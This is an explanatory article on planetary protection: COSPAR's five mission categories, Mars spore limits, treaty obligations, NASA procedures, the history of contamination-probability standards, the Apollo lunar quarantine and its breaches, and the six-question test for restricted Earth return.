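# Planetary protection mission categories and restricted Earth return, compared with biosafety levels and AI safety levels

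## What a planetary protection category is and whom it binds

Planetary protection is the practice of keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds with life or organic matter from Earth, and from bringing anything harmful back. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), a scientific body founded in 1958, sets the international standard, which sorts missions beyond Earth orbit into five categories, each with its own controls. Under the policy that COSPAR (2026) published in January, a probe to Io, Jupiter's volcanic moon, faces almost no controls. Its team only has to file some documents and plan the flight so that spent rocket stages do not hit a protected world. A capsule bringing Martian soil to Earth must not break open on landing, and the soil must stay contained until scientists have tested or sterilised it.

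The scheme addresses two hazards. Forward contamination means carrying Earth organisms or organic matter to another body. Backward contamination means bringing back extraterrestrial material that might harm Earth's biosphere, in which NASA includes the environment, plants, animals and people. COSPAR says that no outbound mission should compromise the scientific study of chemical evolution or of the origin and evolution of life, and that Earth must be protected from whatever a returning spacecraft carries.

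The outbound aim is to protect research, not other worlds for their own sake. Io therefore gets little protection, because COSPAR considers it of no direct interest for understanding how life began. The aim also covers chemical contamination. Nothing from Earth can multiply on the Moon, so NASA's planetary protection staff no longer worry about organisms there. In *Office of Planetary Protection Update*, a presentation to a committee of the US National Academies, Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026) warned instead that gases from engines and hardware can settle in permanently shadowed craters and obscure the chemical record that scientists want to study.

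For the return trip, COSPAR treats the Earth, the Moon and any stations orbiting them as a single environment, so that people can travel freely between them. A Mars capsule delivered to a lunar station would therefore fall under the same rules as one that lands on Earth. NASA's rules for uncrewed flights, *Planetary Protection Provisions for Robotic Extraterrestrial Missions* (2021), also count molecules that propagate by using Earth's biology, such as viruses and prions, as part of the backward hazard.

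### The five categories

A category is the class COSPAR assigns to a combination of target body and mission type. It depends on the body's potential for native life and on how much scientific knowledge could be lost if material from Earth spoiled the evidence. It also depends on whether the mission involves contact with the body, since a flyby or an orbiter is less likely than a lander to leave anything behind.

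| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the study of life's origins | Io probe |
| II | Any mission to a body of significant interest where the chance of harmful contamination is remote | Venus orbiter |
| III | A flyby or orbiter at a body where that chance is significant | Mars orbiter |
| IV | A probe or lander at such a body | Mars rover |
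| V | Any mission that returns samples to the Earth or the Moon | Capsule of Martian soil |

The line between Categories II and III depends on whether the chance of harmful contamination is "remote" or "significant," as COSPAR defines those terms. The chance is remote if the body has no environment where Earth organisms could survive and replicate, or if contamination is very unlikely to reach one. It is significant if the body has places where organisms could grow or where stray organic matter would corrupt the chemical evidence, and contamination could plausibly reach them.

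Controls accumulate from Category I to Category IV. A Category II team writes a short plan naming the places its spacecraft might hit, and afterwards reports the location of any impact. A Category III team also assembles the spacecraft in a cleanroom and may have to reduce its bioburden, the number of living organisms on or in the hardware as measured by a defined test. Category IV adds laboratory counts of those organisms and an analysis of the probability of contamination, and may also require partial sterilisation and a shield to protect clean parts from recontamination. These controls include numerical limits for Mars and the icy worlds.

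What a team must do can depend on the mission's route as well as its target. A Category I asteroid mission that swings past Mars to gain speed is subject to the same considerations about accidental impact as a Mars orbiter.

Categories I to IV rise with scientific sensitivity, and only Category V concerns danger to Earth. Category V is a second label that COSPAR adds to the outbound category, not a step above Category IV. A lander that collects Martian soil and sends it home is in Category IV for the journey out and Category V for the journey back. A mission that fetches rock from the Moon is also in Category V, yet it faces lighter controls than a Mars orbiter that never lands. The scientific consensus is that the Moon has no native life, so its samples come under *unrestricted Earth return*, which adds no controls on the return leg. The strict rules apply to *restricted Earth return*, the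 subclass for Mars and for any small body or icy world whose samples do not pass a six-question assessment.

Two other schemes serve as comparisons for COSPAR's because they also use tiers, with stricter controls for higher assessed hazards. Biosafety levels, BSL-1 to BSL-4, are sets of laboratory practices, equipment and building features matched to the risk of the work. AI safety levels are the AI company Anthropic's tiers of safeguards, which depend on what an AI model can do.

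### The treaty and the voluntary standard

COSPAR cannot enforce any of this. The binding law is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article IX obliges states to explore other bodies "so as to avoid their harmful contamination", to avoid adverse changes in Earth's environment from extraterrestrial matter, and to adopt "appropriate measures" where necessary. These clauses do not define harmful contamination, list specific bodies or set limits.

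COSPAR's policy fills that gap, but it is only one interpretation of the treaty. National agencies have their own interpretations, which agree closely with COSPAR's on this point. NASA's definition of harmful contamination expresses COSPAR's two aims in slightly different words. It covers unwanted material that spoils research into how life and its chemistry began, or that harms people or Earth's biosphere.

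Under Article VI, states bear international responsibility for their national activities in space, whether a government agency or a company carries them out, and a company's activities require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the state. The treaty therefore binds a company planning a Mars lander only through its government, which must impose the treaty's duties through a licence or a similar instrument. Each government largely decides how strictly to do this.

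COSPAR has become more explicit about the limits of its role. In an editorial to the previous edition of the policy, COSPAR (2024) explained that it had added the label "international voluntary and non-legally binding standard" so that no one would describe the policy as mandatory for meeting Article IX. The drafters also cited Article VI, where earlier editions had cited only Article IX. They replaced "requirements" with "guidelines" and stated for the first time that a mission may tailor its controls as long as it still meets the objectives.

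Until 2024, COSPAR recommended that its members send it information about the procedures and computations behind each flight. Since then, its main recommendation has been that whoever flies the mission give a reasoned argument to the authority that approves it, with a summary for COSPAR. The editorial presents this as a way "to limit the perception of COSPAR as a regulator" and to avoid holding confidential information about other people's spacecraft. The technical content of the guidelines did not change.

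COSPAR has only partly moved away from regulatory language. In the 2026 edition it still writes that all entities operating beyond Earth orbit "must implement controls", attaches a "requirement" to Mars landers that look for life, and describes the ban on a destructive landing as an "absolute prohibition". The preamble makes clear that the document is not a regulation, although those passages alone would suggest that it is. A state could in principle satisfy Article IX by other means if it could defend them.

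The standard carries weight partly because of who writes it. COSPAR's Panel on Planetary Protection combines agency representatives with specialists in fields from microbiology to space law, and its members in 2025 came from the United States, Europe, China, Russia, India, Japan and the United Arab Emirates, among others. The Panel reviews new evidence and recommends changes, which COSPAR's governing bodies then have to validate. For example, the Panel endorsed the current edition's rules for icy worlds on 6 October 2025, and the COSPAR Bureau approved them on 7 November. *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update To The Mars Planetary* (Cowing, 2026) reprints COSPAR's notice that the Panel endorsed a revision of the Mars rules on 29 September 2026. The January text remains the policy until the Bureau approves that revision.

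### Agency rules, and who assigns a category

A voluntary standard becomes binding when an agency writes it into its own rules. NASA's *Provisions* (NPR 8715.24) took effect on 24 September 2021 and are mandatory for NASA employees. Contractors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the research centre in California that manages many of the agency's planetary missions, have to comply only as far as their contracts specify. NASA sets out the technical requirements in a companion standard, NASA-STD-8719.27.

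NASA calls COSPAR's policy "an accepted approach" for demonstrating compliance with the treaty and takes its guidance from the August 2020 edition. COSPAR has issued three editions since, in 2021, 2024 and 2026. A change in COSPAR's text therefore does not automatically change what a NASA engineer must do. However, NASA also expects projects to follow current scientific consensus, so newer COSPAR guidance can still affect them.

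The European Cooperation for Space Standardization issued Europe's own standard, ECSS-U-ST-20C, on 1 August 2019. COSPAR cites this standard as a source for its own rules on Mars orbiters.

NASA assigns planetary protection categories to its own missions under NPR 8715.24; COSPAR does not categorize individual missions. The mission's project manager proposes a category and supports it with a description of the target and the location on it, any other bodies along the trajectory, the hardware, any self-propelled secondary payloads, and the plan for the end of the mission. A team that wants to bring samples back must also argue for restricted or unrestricted return. The head of the NASA directorate that sponsors the mission then assigns the category, with the agreement of the Planetary Protection Officer or, for the more sensitive categories, of the agency's Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance,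 who acts on the Officer's recommendation.

A mission needs its category early because cleanliness is hard to add to a finished spacecraft. NASA wants a preliminary category by the mission concept review and a final one by the system requirements review. If the team later changes the trajectory or another element of its request, it must obtain the category again. The category may also change if the team wants to extend the mission past its planned end.

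The independence of this check depends partly on where the Officer sits in the organisation. Until 2017, NASA's planetary protection office was part of the science directorate, which sponsors most of the planetary probes whose categories the office reviews. That year NASA moved the office to the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance.

COSPAR's role is advisory. Its Panel will assess a mission if a state asks. COSPAR also recommends that teams share their protection plan before launch, report on their procedures within six months after launch, and report within a year of the mission's end on any areas they may have contaminated.

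On joint missions, the lead partner is responsible for the category and for showing compliance. NASA also has some influence over flights it does not lead. It may supply hardware, data or deep-space communications to another organisation's mission if the recipient makes "reasonable efforts" to take measures broadly in line with COSPAR's policy, or with what NASA would do on a similar flight. A company that needs none of this support faces only what its own government demands under Article VI.

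It is unclear whether NPR 8715.24 is still in force. It was due to expire on 24 September 2026, and no renewal or successor was known by early December. Benardini and colleagues said in March that they were expanding it to cover crewed missions and hoped to have a draft for internal review in about four to six months. That schedule would have left NASA little or no time to issue a final version before the old one expired. NASA had by then already cancelled its separate interim directive on crewed missions to Mars.

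New orders came within days of the expiry date, but they do not resolve the matter. Cowing published the text on 29 September in *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (2026). In it, NASA's head, Jared Isaacman, orders an immediate return to a single limit on the probability of contamination per mission, as a baseline while the agency reconsiders its detailed rules on bioburden. Missions that search for life in target regions keep their existing requirements. Isaacman asks the Planetary Protection Officer for recommendations by December 2026 on every body NASA explores, but he does not mention NPR 8715.24 or the procedure for assigning categories. Meanwhile, a NASA team has been assessing the forward contamination rules for Mars. Cowing reported on 26 October in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (2026) that the team's findings would go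 to Isaacman within weeks, and to other scientists only after approval.

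## 1958 to 1984: from one probability standard to five categories

International planetary protection began with a rule similar to the limit on contamination probability that Isaacman told NASA to bring back in September 2026. Between 1964 and 1984, COSPAR set a maximum probability instead of using categories, and each space agency had to show by calculation that its missions stayed below it.

Scientists raised concerns about contamination before they had a numerical standard for it. In March 1958 the US National Academy of Sciences warned that careless early flights could permanently spoil later experiments on the Moon and planets, and it asked the International Council of Scientific Unions to study the risk. The council's ad hoc committee recommended a code of conduct and proposed that the newly founded COSPAR take over the problem. NASA made its own rule in October 1959, when Abe Silverstein,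 its director of space flight programs, ordered engineers to sterilise every payload that might hit a celestial body.

Taken literally, that meant killing or removing every microbe on board, which nobody could do. Ranger, NASA's first series of Moon probes, showed the difficulty. Engineers heated its components to 125 °C for 24 hours, because stronger heating often broke the electronics and weaker heating generally left some organisms alive. They then had to assemble, test and repair the spacecraft without recontaminating it, and before launch they filled the rocket's nose cone with a toxic gas for 11 hours. *When Biospheres Collide* (Meltzer, 2011) recounts that the first five Rangers all failed or fell short, three of them after heat and gas treatment, and that critics blamed the sterilisation. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) stopped heating Ranger parts in late 1962.

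A limit on the probability of contamination was a more workable standard. At a NASA conference in July 1962, L. D. Jaffe of JPL estimated that the best available methods could hold the chance of a surviving microbe to one in 10,000 per landing, and the participants adopted that as their goal for planetary flights. COSPAR adopted the same figure in 1964, using a model by the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman. The model was meant to estimate how clean each spacecraft had to be for scientists to finish searching for life on Mars before accidental contamination ruined the search. Sagan and Coleman assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 biological experiments, according to *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a chapter of a 2006 National Academies report on Mars.

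### One in 10,000 and one in 1,000

COSPAR's early standards used a probability of one in 10,000 for some events and one in 1,000 for others. Histories of the subject differ on which figure was the standard.

Resolution 26.5 of 1964, which Stabekis (2017) reproduces in *COSPAR Policy Development Process*, set limits for individual spacecraft. For a craft meant to land or enter an atmosphere, the chance of even one living organism on board had to be below one in 10,000. For an unsterilised flyby or orbiter, the chance of accidentally hitting the planet could not exceed three in 100,000.

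The one-in-1,000 limit caps the chance that all missions together contaminate a planet during the *period of biological exploration*, when scientists need it clean to search for life. A COSPAR subcommittee recommended this figure in May 1966, NASA adopted it in September 1967, and COSPAR accepted it as its basic objective in Decision 16 of 1969. That decision assumed 100 missions over a 20-year period ending in 1988. An equal split would have allowed each mission a one-in-100,000 chance of contaminating the planet.

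Several sources misdate the planetary limit. Hall, who worked on the subject at NASA, attributes it to the 1964 resolution in *Planetary Quarantine*. The National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) dates it to 1967, which matches NASA's directive but not COSPAR's decision. A NASA-funded report from 1981 places it in the Outer Space Treaty, which contains no numerical limits. The 1964 resolution, as Stabekis quotes it, has only the two limits for individual spacecraft. When COSPAR amended its guidelines in 1984, it dated them to 1964 and 1966, which also suggests that the planetary limit came later.

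The two standards are compatible. If 60 landers had each carried the maximum risk, the chance that at least one had a living organism on board would have been about 6 in 1,000. The chance of contaminating the planet would have been lower, because the organism would still have had to survive the flight, escape from the hardware and multiply.

### How Viking met the standard

COSPAR divided the planetary allowance among countries. The United States and the Soviet Union each received 4.4 chances in 10,000, and all other countries shared the remaining 1.2. NASA then divided the American share among its missions.

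NASA's two Viking missions, each with an orbiter and a lander, left for Mars in 1975. NASA first allowed each mission a 7.2 in 100,000 chance of contaminating the planet. After Mariner probes flew to Mars successfully, it raised the allowance to 1 in 10,000 per launch, or 2 in 10,000 for the pair.

To stay within that limit, NASA assembled the landers in cleanrooms, sealed each one inside a protective shell called a bioshield, and heated the whole lander. Dry heat kills spores at a fairly regular rate. Engineers call the time needed to kill 90% of them at a given temperature the *D-value*. Heating for four times the D-value leaves one spore in 10,000 alive. The accepted figures for Viking are up to 300,000 spores on a lander's surfaces before heating and 30 afterwards. The second figure was calculated, since nobody opened the shell to count the surviving spores.

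By one estimate, the treatment left a wide margin. *New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* applied a more detailed method to the 1975 flights and estimated the risk at 6 in a million per lander, about a seventeenth of what NASA had allowed.

### Why the calculation was hard to apply

To check a mission against its allowance, engineers multiplied a series of estimates. The National Academies give a simple version of the formula:

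P<sub>c</sub> = N<sub>0</sub> × R × P<sub>S</sub> × P<sub>I</sub> × P<sub>R</sub> × P<sub>g</sub>

Here P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of contamination, N<sub>0</sub> is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive. P<sub>S</sub> is the probability that an organism survives the flight and entry, P<sub>I</sub> that the spacecraft hits the surface, P<sub>R</sub> that the organism gets out of the hardware, and P<sub>g</sub> that it then multiplies. The formula works as long as the product is far below 1.

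Engineers could test some of these terms. To estimate P<sub>R</sub>, for instance, Boeing put microbes into pellets of spacecraft material, then shattered the pellets in high-speed impacts or sandblasted them to imitate Martian wind. Engineers could not test P<sub>g</sub> this way, because nobody knew enough about conditions on Mars. In 1962 Jaffe put the chance of growth there at close to 1. In 1970 the National Academy's Space Science Board recommended one in 10,000. By 1978, after Viking had returned its results, a committee of the board had lowered the estimate to less than one in 10 billion for the surface outside the polar regions. It gave one in 100 million for the ground below and one in 10 million for the polar caps.

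These guesses could decide whether a mission needed sterilisation at all. Suppose a lander carries 300,000 organisms, all of which survive the trip and escape. With the 1970 estimate, about 30 would be expected to multiply, so contamination is practically certain. Heating that kills all but one in 10,000 lowers the probability to 3 in 1,000, which is still 30 times Viking's allowance. The team would have to justify lower probabilities of survival and release to make up the difference. With the 1978 estimate for the surface, the same lander has a contamination probability of 3 in 100,000 without any heating, which is within the allowance.

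*A Proposed New Policy for Planetary Protection* (Barengoltz, Bergstrom and colleagues, 1981) reports that members of the committee that produced the 1978 values called it inappropriate to assign probabilities to "phenomena that are qualitatively unknown". They supplied a value for the outer planets, below one in 100 trillion, only so that NASA could meet its commitment to a mathematical demonstration. At that value, a spacecraft with 100 times the usual number of microbes would still have passed.

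The allowances also depended on a forecast of how many missions would fly. Levinthal, Lederberg and Sagan (1968) noted in *Relationship of Planetary Quarantine to Biological Search Strategy* that the standard assumed as many as 60 missions, and that new data from Mars had opened a debate about it. COSPAR's figure of 100 missions by 1988 proved far too high. By 1981 NASA did not expect to return to Mars until the 1990s.

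Finally, the rule distinguished poorly between missions. NASA classed flights by mission type alone, apart from an exemption for the Sun and Mercury, so a flyby of Saturn was in the same class as a flyby of Mars. All sample returns were treated alike, wherever the samples came from. Barengoltz and colleagues judged the requirements excessive for Voyager, which flew past the outer planets, and ambiguous for Pioneer Venus. Each new project had to negotiate its own parameter values, and many asked for waivers.

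### The 1984 decision

Jack Barengoltz and colleagues proposed removing the probability limit from the basic policy and assigning controls directly to combinations of target and mission. NASA took the idea to COSPAR in 1982, and Donald DeVincenzi, Perry Stabekis and Barengoltz published it in 1983. COSPAR adopted it in 1984 as Internal Decision 7/84. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) found that NASA's science and policy had provided the basis for practically all of COSPAR's substantive guidelines.

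The decision dropped the "basic probability of one in one thousand" as the guiding criterion. COSPAR instead called for controls on certain missions "in accordance with a specified range of requirements", set out in five categories. Each combination of target body and mission type would be assigned to a category based on the best available scientific advice from several disciplines.

A mission's category depends on its target body, which reflects how much there is to lose, and its mission type, which reflects how likely the spacecraft is to deliver contamination. A lander takes its microbes to the surface by design, so P<sub>I</sub> is 1 and its team has to limit the number of microbes on board. A flyby of the same planet delivers microbes only if it hits the planet by accident. If the chance of that is one in 100, the expected number of organisms reaching the surface is a hundredth of what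 the same hardware would deliver by landing. The flyby team can therefore keep the risk low through navigation, without heat-sterilizing the spacecraft.

### Categories I to III today

COSPAR has revised the details since 1984 but kept the structure. **Category I** has no biological controls. The 2026 text is inconsistent about paperwork for this category. COSPAR marks documentation and trajectory biasing as applicable in one table of examples but lists no documents in another.

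In *trajectory biasing*, navigators first aim a spacecraft to miss its target by hundreds or thousands of kilometres, then correct its course in steps as tracking improves. If they lose control before the last correction, the spacecraft flies past. The method also keeps spent rocket stages away from the target. For Mars, COSPAR recommends that the chance of any part of the launch vehicle hitting the planet within 50 years be no more than one in 10,000.

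**Category II** mainly requires records. Besides its short plan, the team files reports before and after launch, after reaching the target and at the end of the mission. In general it should also supply an organic inventory, a list of every organic material on board with a total mass above one kilogram. Scientists who later find carbon compounds can check the inventory when assessing whether a spacecraft brought them. The inventory does not limit what engineers may use. The Moon has its own subcategories, with different inventory rules.

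COSPAR also lists cleanrooms for Category II missions to the outer planets and their satellites. This continues its 1976 recommendation to use Viking-style cleanrooms for those missions, even though it considered Earth organisms extremely unlikely to grow there.

COSPAR recommends that Category III missions use cleanrooms rated ISO class 8 or better on the international scale for rooms with filtered air. The mission team also documents how it controls contamination and lists the organic materials.

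A Mars orbiter's team then has two options. It can show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft hitting Mars, including through failures, is at most 1 in 100 during the first 20 years after launch and at most 5 in 100 from then until year 50. Or it can make the orbiter as clean as an ordinary Mars lander, in which case the impact limits do not apply. For a mission that needs a low orbit, where even a thin atmosphere can drag a spacecraft down within decades, cleaning may be easier than guaranteeing a long orbital life. For icy worlds, COSPAR instead limits the chance of introducing a living organism into a potentially habitable environment.

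### Category IV and the Mars limits

**Category IV** teams also write plans for reducing and counting the microbes on board. For Mars, COSPAR divides the category by what the lander will do. Subcategories IVa and IVb date from 1994 and take their microbe limits from the Viking landers, IVa from before the landers were heated and IVb from after. COSPAR added IVc in 2002 for *special regions*, places where Earth organisms are likely to multiply or where Martian life might well exist.

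| Subcategory | What the lander does | Spore limit |
|---|---|---|
| IVa | Carries no instruments to look for living organisms | Average of 300 per square metre; 300,000 on surfaces; 500,000 in total |
| IVb | Looks for living organisms | IVa limits, plus 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander or of the parts that handle samples |
| IVc | Enters a special region | IVa limits, plus 30 on the surfaces of the whole lander or, in some cases, of the parts that touch the region |

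The total of 500,000 includes spores that swabs cannot reach, some between fastened surfaces and others inside paint, glue, foam and similar materials.

A lander with 1,000 square metres of surface, including internal surfaces open to the air, would carry 300,000 spores at the permitted average of 300 per square metre, exactly the surface limit. It could carry another 200,000 in its joints and materials. A lander with twice the surface area would have to average no more than 150 per square metre, because the surface limit does not rise with size.

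If the first lander is to search for life, its team can heat it until only one spore in 10,000 survives. This reduces the 300,000 surface spores to 30, or about one for every 33 square metres. No swab survey could reliably confirm a density that low, so COSPAR accepts a count made before the treatment, combined with the known effectiveness of the method, as NASA did with Viking.

Sterilising a whole lander is expensive and hard on electronics, so COSPAR allows alternatives. A IVb team may treat only the equipment that collects, moves and analyses samples, if it keeps the rest of the lander from recontaminating that equipment. It may also use a different limit if the sensitivity of its instruments calls for one. A IVc team may restrict treatment to part of the lander only if the lander comes down outside the special region and then drives or drills into it. If it lands inside the region, the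 whole lander must meet the limit of 30.

The two stricter subcategories address different risks. A life-detection instrument could detect microbes it brought from Earth, and the false alarm would affect later missions. In a special region, microbes from Earth could multiply. COSPAR treats growth as possible only where the temperature is above −28 °C and the *water activity* above 0.5. Water activity measures how much of the water organisms can use, on a scale where pure water is 1. COSPAR has not yet identified any special region on the basis of possible Martian life.

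### What a spore count measures

These limits define a "spore" by a laboratory test. A technician takes a sample from the hardware, heats it to 80 °C for 15 minutes, spreads it on a standard nutrient gel and keeps it at 32 °C for 72 hours. Each colony counts as one spore, so COSPAR counts only microbes that survive the heat, feed on organic matter, use oxygen and grow at moderate temperatures. Viking's planners chose bacterial spores as the indicator because spores resist harsh conditions, including the dry heat used for sterilisation.

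This makes the count useful for comparing one spacecraft with another and for checking whether cleaning has worked, but it is a poor measure of how many microbes are present and of what kinds. The National Academies noted in 2006 that culture methods can miss as many as 99 percent of the microbes in a population. The standard test does not detect organisms that need cold, grow slowly or cannot tolerate oxygen, some of which might be better suited to Mars than those that form colonies. It also does not identify the species it finds. A lander with a count of 30 spores may therefore carry many more than 30 living organisms.

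The spore count for the inside of the hardware is even less reliable. Engineers cannot sample the interior of a glued joint without destroying it, so they multiply the amount of material by an assumed density of spores. The National Academies pointed out that NASA's assumed densities came from work done before Viking, on materials and manufacturing methods that may no longer be representative.

### The probabilities that remained

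The 1984 reform eliminated probability calculations for many missions, but for Mars and the icy worlds it changed the form of the rule more than its basis. COSPAR still lets teams control contamination either by calculating its probability or by measuring how clean the spacecraft is. Under the 2026 guideline, where no other number applies, the chance of contaminating a planetary body during the period of biological exploration should be no more than one in 1,000, the same limit that COSPAR dropped as its guiding criterion in 1984.

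COSPAR explains in a note that the IVa spore limits also evolved from a probability-based approach, which assumed a one-in-10,000 chance of suitable growth conditions on Mars. The National Academies observed that anyone who fixes both an acceptable risk and a number of spores has implicitly chosen a value for P<sub>g</sub>.

If a single IVa lander could use up the whole one-in-1,000 allowance, and all 300,000 of its surface spores survived and escaped, each spore's chance of multiplying could be no more than about 3 in a billion for the lander to stay within the limit. The 1978 estimate for the Martian surface is well below that, but the estimate for the ground underneath is about three times that. On those figures, an unheated lander would meet the limit if its microbes stayed on the surface, but not if they were released underground.

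The scientific justification for the limits had also shifted by the time COSPAR adopted them. In 1992 the US National Research Council concluded that Earth organisms were so unlikely to grow on Mars that severe cleaning was no longer necessary just to stop them spreading. It still wanted clean landers, because stray microbes could mislead later searches for life. It also endorsed replacing probability values with categories, while still relying on the cleanliness levels that Viking had reached under the old system.

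The 1969 rule's shared allowance for each planet largely disappeared. Each mission had drawn on that finite allowance, and NASA had tracked how much of it past flights had used. The IVa limits instead apply to each lander separately, and the 50-year period for Mars restarts with every launch. Ten landers could therefore carry a total of five million spores to Mars without any of them exceeding the limits.

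## Restricted Earth return and the six-question test, 1969 to 2026

The spore limits apply to the outbound journey. COSPAR's controls on the return journey range from none to full containment, depending on where the sample comes from. NASA first attempted full containment with the Apollo Moon landings, 15 years before COSPAR adopted the five categories.

### The Apollo quarantine

In July 1964 a conference of US health, agriculture, wildlife and space officials concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. They recommended isolating the astronauts, the spacecraft and all lunar material, holding the crew for at least three weeks, and examining the samples behind "absolute biological barriers". Until then NASA had been planning its lunar laboratory in Houston without a quarantine, according to a chronology in the National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian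 Samples* (2002). Staff at NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center argued that material near the lunar surface was surely sterile. The Public Health Service disagreed, and its representative said an effective quarantine would be worth even $50 million, more than five times the projected cost of the laboratory.

NASA organised the programme in three phases. The crew would try to keep lunar dust out of the capsule on the flight home, recovery teams would isolate the crew, capsule and samples during transport, and the Lunar Receiving Laboratory would hold everything until release.

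The recovery at sea was the weakest part. NASA had planned to hoist the capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew inside and open it only after connecting it to a containment facility. In October 1966 it found that no carrier had a deck crane rated for that lift in high seas, so the astronauts would have to climb out in open water, wearing isolation garments. An interagency committee on back contamination accepted this because the capsule's air system was supposed to filter out dust and microbes during the return flight.

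By April 1968 the committee had doubts about the filtering. It had also learned that the capsule would vent cabin air into the atmosphere during descent, at 10,000 feet (about 3,000 metres). A filter would have weighed 30 pounds (14 kilograms). NASA decided that was too heavy and left the vent unfiltered. The quarantine rules also put the crew's lives first, so recovery teams would have broken containment if the capsule had started to sink.

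Preparations in Houston went little better. The test plan set aside 1.2 kilograms of lunar material, about 5% of the expected load, for tests on animals, plants, eggs and tissue cultures. To keep the work manageable, the planners looked only for infectious organisms rather than for any form of life. The laboratory's technical staff found a rehearsal in June 1969 as unsatisfactory as one in March, but the acting director declared the June rehearsal a success and certified the building as ready.

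Apollo 11 splashed down on 24 July 1969. The next day a photo technician got black dust all over his hand from a film magazine that Buzz Aldrin had dropped on the Moon. The technician, who was already in quarantine, took a five-minute shower. On 1 August a glove ruptured in the vacuum system, sending two technicians into quarantine, and on 5 August a leaking autoclave, used to sterilise equipment, exposed four more people. W. D. Compton's NASA history *Where No Man Has Gone Before* (1989), hosted on Apollo Explorer, describes these incidents. While the Apollo 12 samples were being examined that December, a cut glove put 11 people into quarantine. Others who had been exposed left the area before the guards arrived.

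The historian Dagomar Degroot has since studied the inspections and tests that revealed cracked, leaking and flooded equipment. DT Next's *Cosmic luck* reports his finding that lunar material reached 24 workers in the weeks after Apollo 11 returned, and that the containment failures were "largely hidden from the public". *The Apollo moon landing was real, but NASA's quarantine procedure was not* instead describes the 24 as employees exposed while helping the astronauts disembark, so the figure is an uncertain measure of how often the laboratory itself failed. IFLScience quotes Degroot as writing that tests had been uncovering critical problems with the autoclaves for almost a year, and that federal officials had repeatedly warned NASA to fix them.

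In its 2002 report, the National Research Council judged the quarantine a failure. It concluded that any lethal microbes in the Moon rocks would have infected Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston. It attributed the failure partly to poor motivation. Many of the laboratory's scientists considered the Moon obviously sterile and knew that the splashdown had already exposed the ocean, so they saw little point in the inconvenience. Because many breaches went unreported, the known incidents are a minimum.

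NASA ended the quarantine on 28 April 1971, after life-detection experiments on samples from Apollo 11, 12 and 14 had found nothing. The leaks do not undermine that result, since a laboratory can leak and still show that nothing in the samples grows. But the protocol, as Degroot writes, "looked like a success only because it was not needed", so the absence of an outbreak is very weak evidence that the containment worked.

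The laboratory had also begun to handle rocks in nitrogen-filled cabinets kept slightly above atmospheric pressure. Any leak would blow outwards, which kept the samples clean but would have carried any microbes towards the staff, and restricted return requires protecting both.

### What restricted return demands

Under COSPAR's 2026 policy, controls begin before launch. Unless COSPAR's guidelines specifically exempt it, a restricted-return mission should meet the cleanliness rules for its outbound category, and a Mars lander should meet those for Category IVb even if it carries no life-detection instruments. The rules are again meant to prevent a false alarm, which here could also keep scientists from releasing the sample.

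On the return leg, the capsule must not suffer a destructive impact. The mission must also *break the chain of contact*, meaning that nothing exposed to the target body may reach the Earth-Moon system unless it is sterile or contained. COSPAR counts any material that accidentally sticks to the spacecraft as part of the sample, and it applies the rule to any hardware exposed to an unsterilised particle from the target. If a robotic arm puts a sealed tube into a return capsule and leaves dust on the outside of the capsule, the chain is not broken until the team sterilises the dusty surface, encloses it or leaves it behind in space.

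Once the sample is on Earth, scientists should analyse it promptly under strict containment, using the most sensitive methods available. They may distribute portions only after a programme of life detection and biohazard testing, or after treating them with a proven sterilisation process. If they detect something from beyond Earth that replicates, the sample should stay contained unless they sterilise it effectively.

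COSPAR says that universal biohazard tests and proven sterilisation methods "might not be credible" until scientists have looked for evidence of life in the samples, and that studying an organism they had found could lead to more realistic protocols. This is a serious gap, because a test on mice or cultured cells can only detect harm to mice or cultured cells. Heating or irradiating the sample avoids some of the difficulty, but it can damage the organic compounds that make the sample worth having. It also relies on alien organisms being no tougher than the microbes used to prove the method.

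COSPAR recommends abandoning a sample in two situations. The first is when new data or a change in scientific consensus moves the mission from unrestricted to restricted return during the flight, and the team cannot assure a safe return. The second is when the team of a restricted mission believes the containment has failed and cannot sterilise the sample. In either case, a spacecraft that has already collected the sample should not return to the Earth or the Moon.

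If an unrestricted mission were reclassified as restricted, its engineers would probably be unable to assure a safe return, because they would have had no planetary protection reason to build a sealed container or a capsule that can survive a crash. They would also need enough fuel and control to steer the spacecraft away from Earth.

COSPAR has softened the wording of this rule. In the edition that COSPAR (2021) approved five years earlier, the sample "shall be abandoned" and the spacecraft "must not be allowed to return". The current edition uses "should" for both, in line with COSPAR's wish not to look like a regulator. The US recommendations of 1998, on which COSPAR based its test for small bodies, were also stricter because they called for sterilising the sample or leaving it in space if nobody could *verify* the containment on the way home. COSPAR's rule applies when the team thinks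 the containment has been compromised. If a broken sensor left the state of the seal unknown, the 1998 rule would clearly apply, but a team might argue that COSPAR's did not.

### The six questions

Mars samples are restricted by name. For asteroids, comets, small moons and icy worlds, COSPAR relies on a test from the National Research Council's *Evaluating the Biological Potential in Samples Returned from Planetary Satellites* (1998). NASA had asked the Council whether samples from such places might contain anything alive. With no direct evidence of life on any of them, a task group worked from what organisms on Earth need and what kills them. It wrote six questions, each asking whether "the preponderance of scientific evidence" supports a reason not to worry. In plain words, they are:

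1. Has the body never had liquid water?
2. Has it never had a source of energy that life could use?
3. Has it never had enough organic matter to support life, or enough carbon dioxide or carbonate, with suitable chemicals, for organisms to make their own?
4. Has it been hotter than 160 °C since its liquid water disappeared?
5. Has it received enough radiation to sterilise organisms like those on Earth?
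6. Does equivalent material already reach Earth naturally, for example as meteorites?

In the six-question test, "yes" is always the reassuring answer. COSPAR restricts a sample only if every answer is "no" or "uncertain", so a single "yes" makes the return unrestricted.

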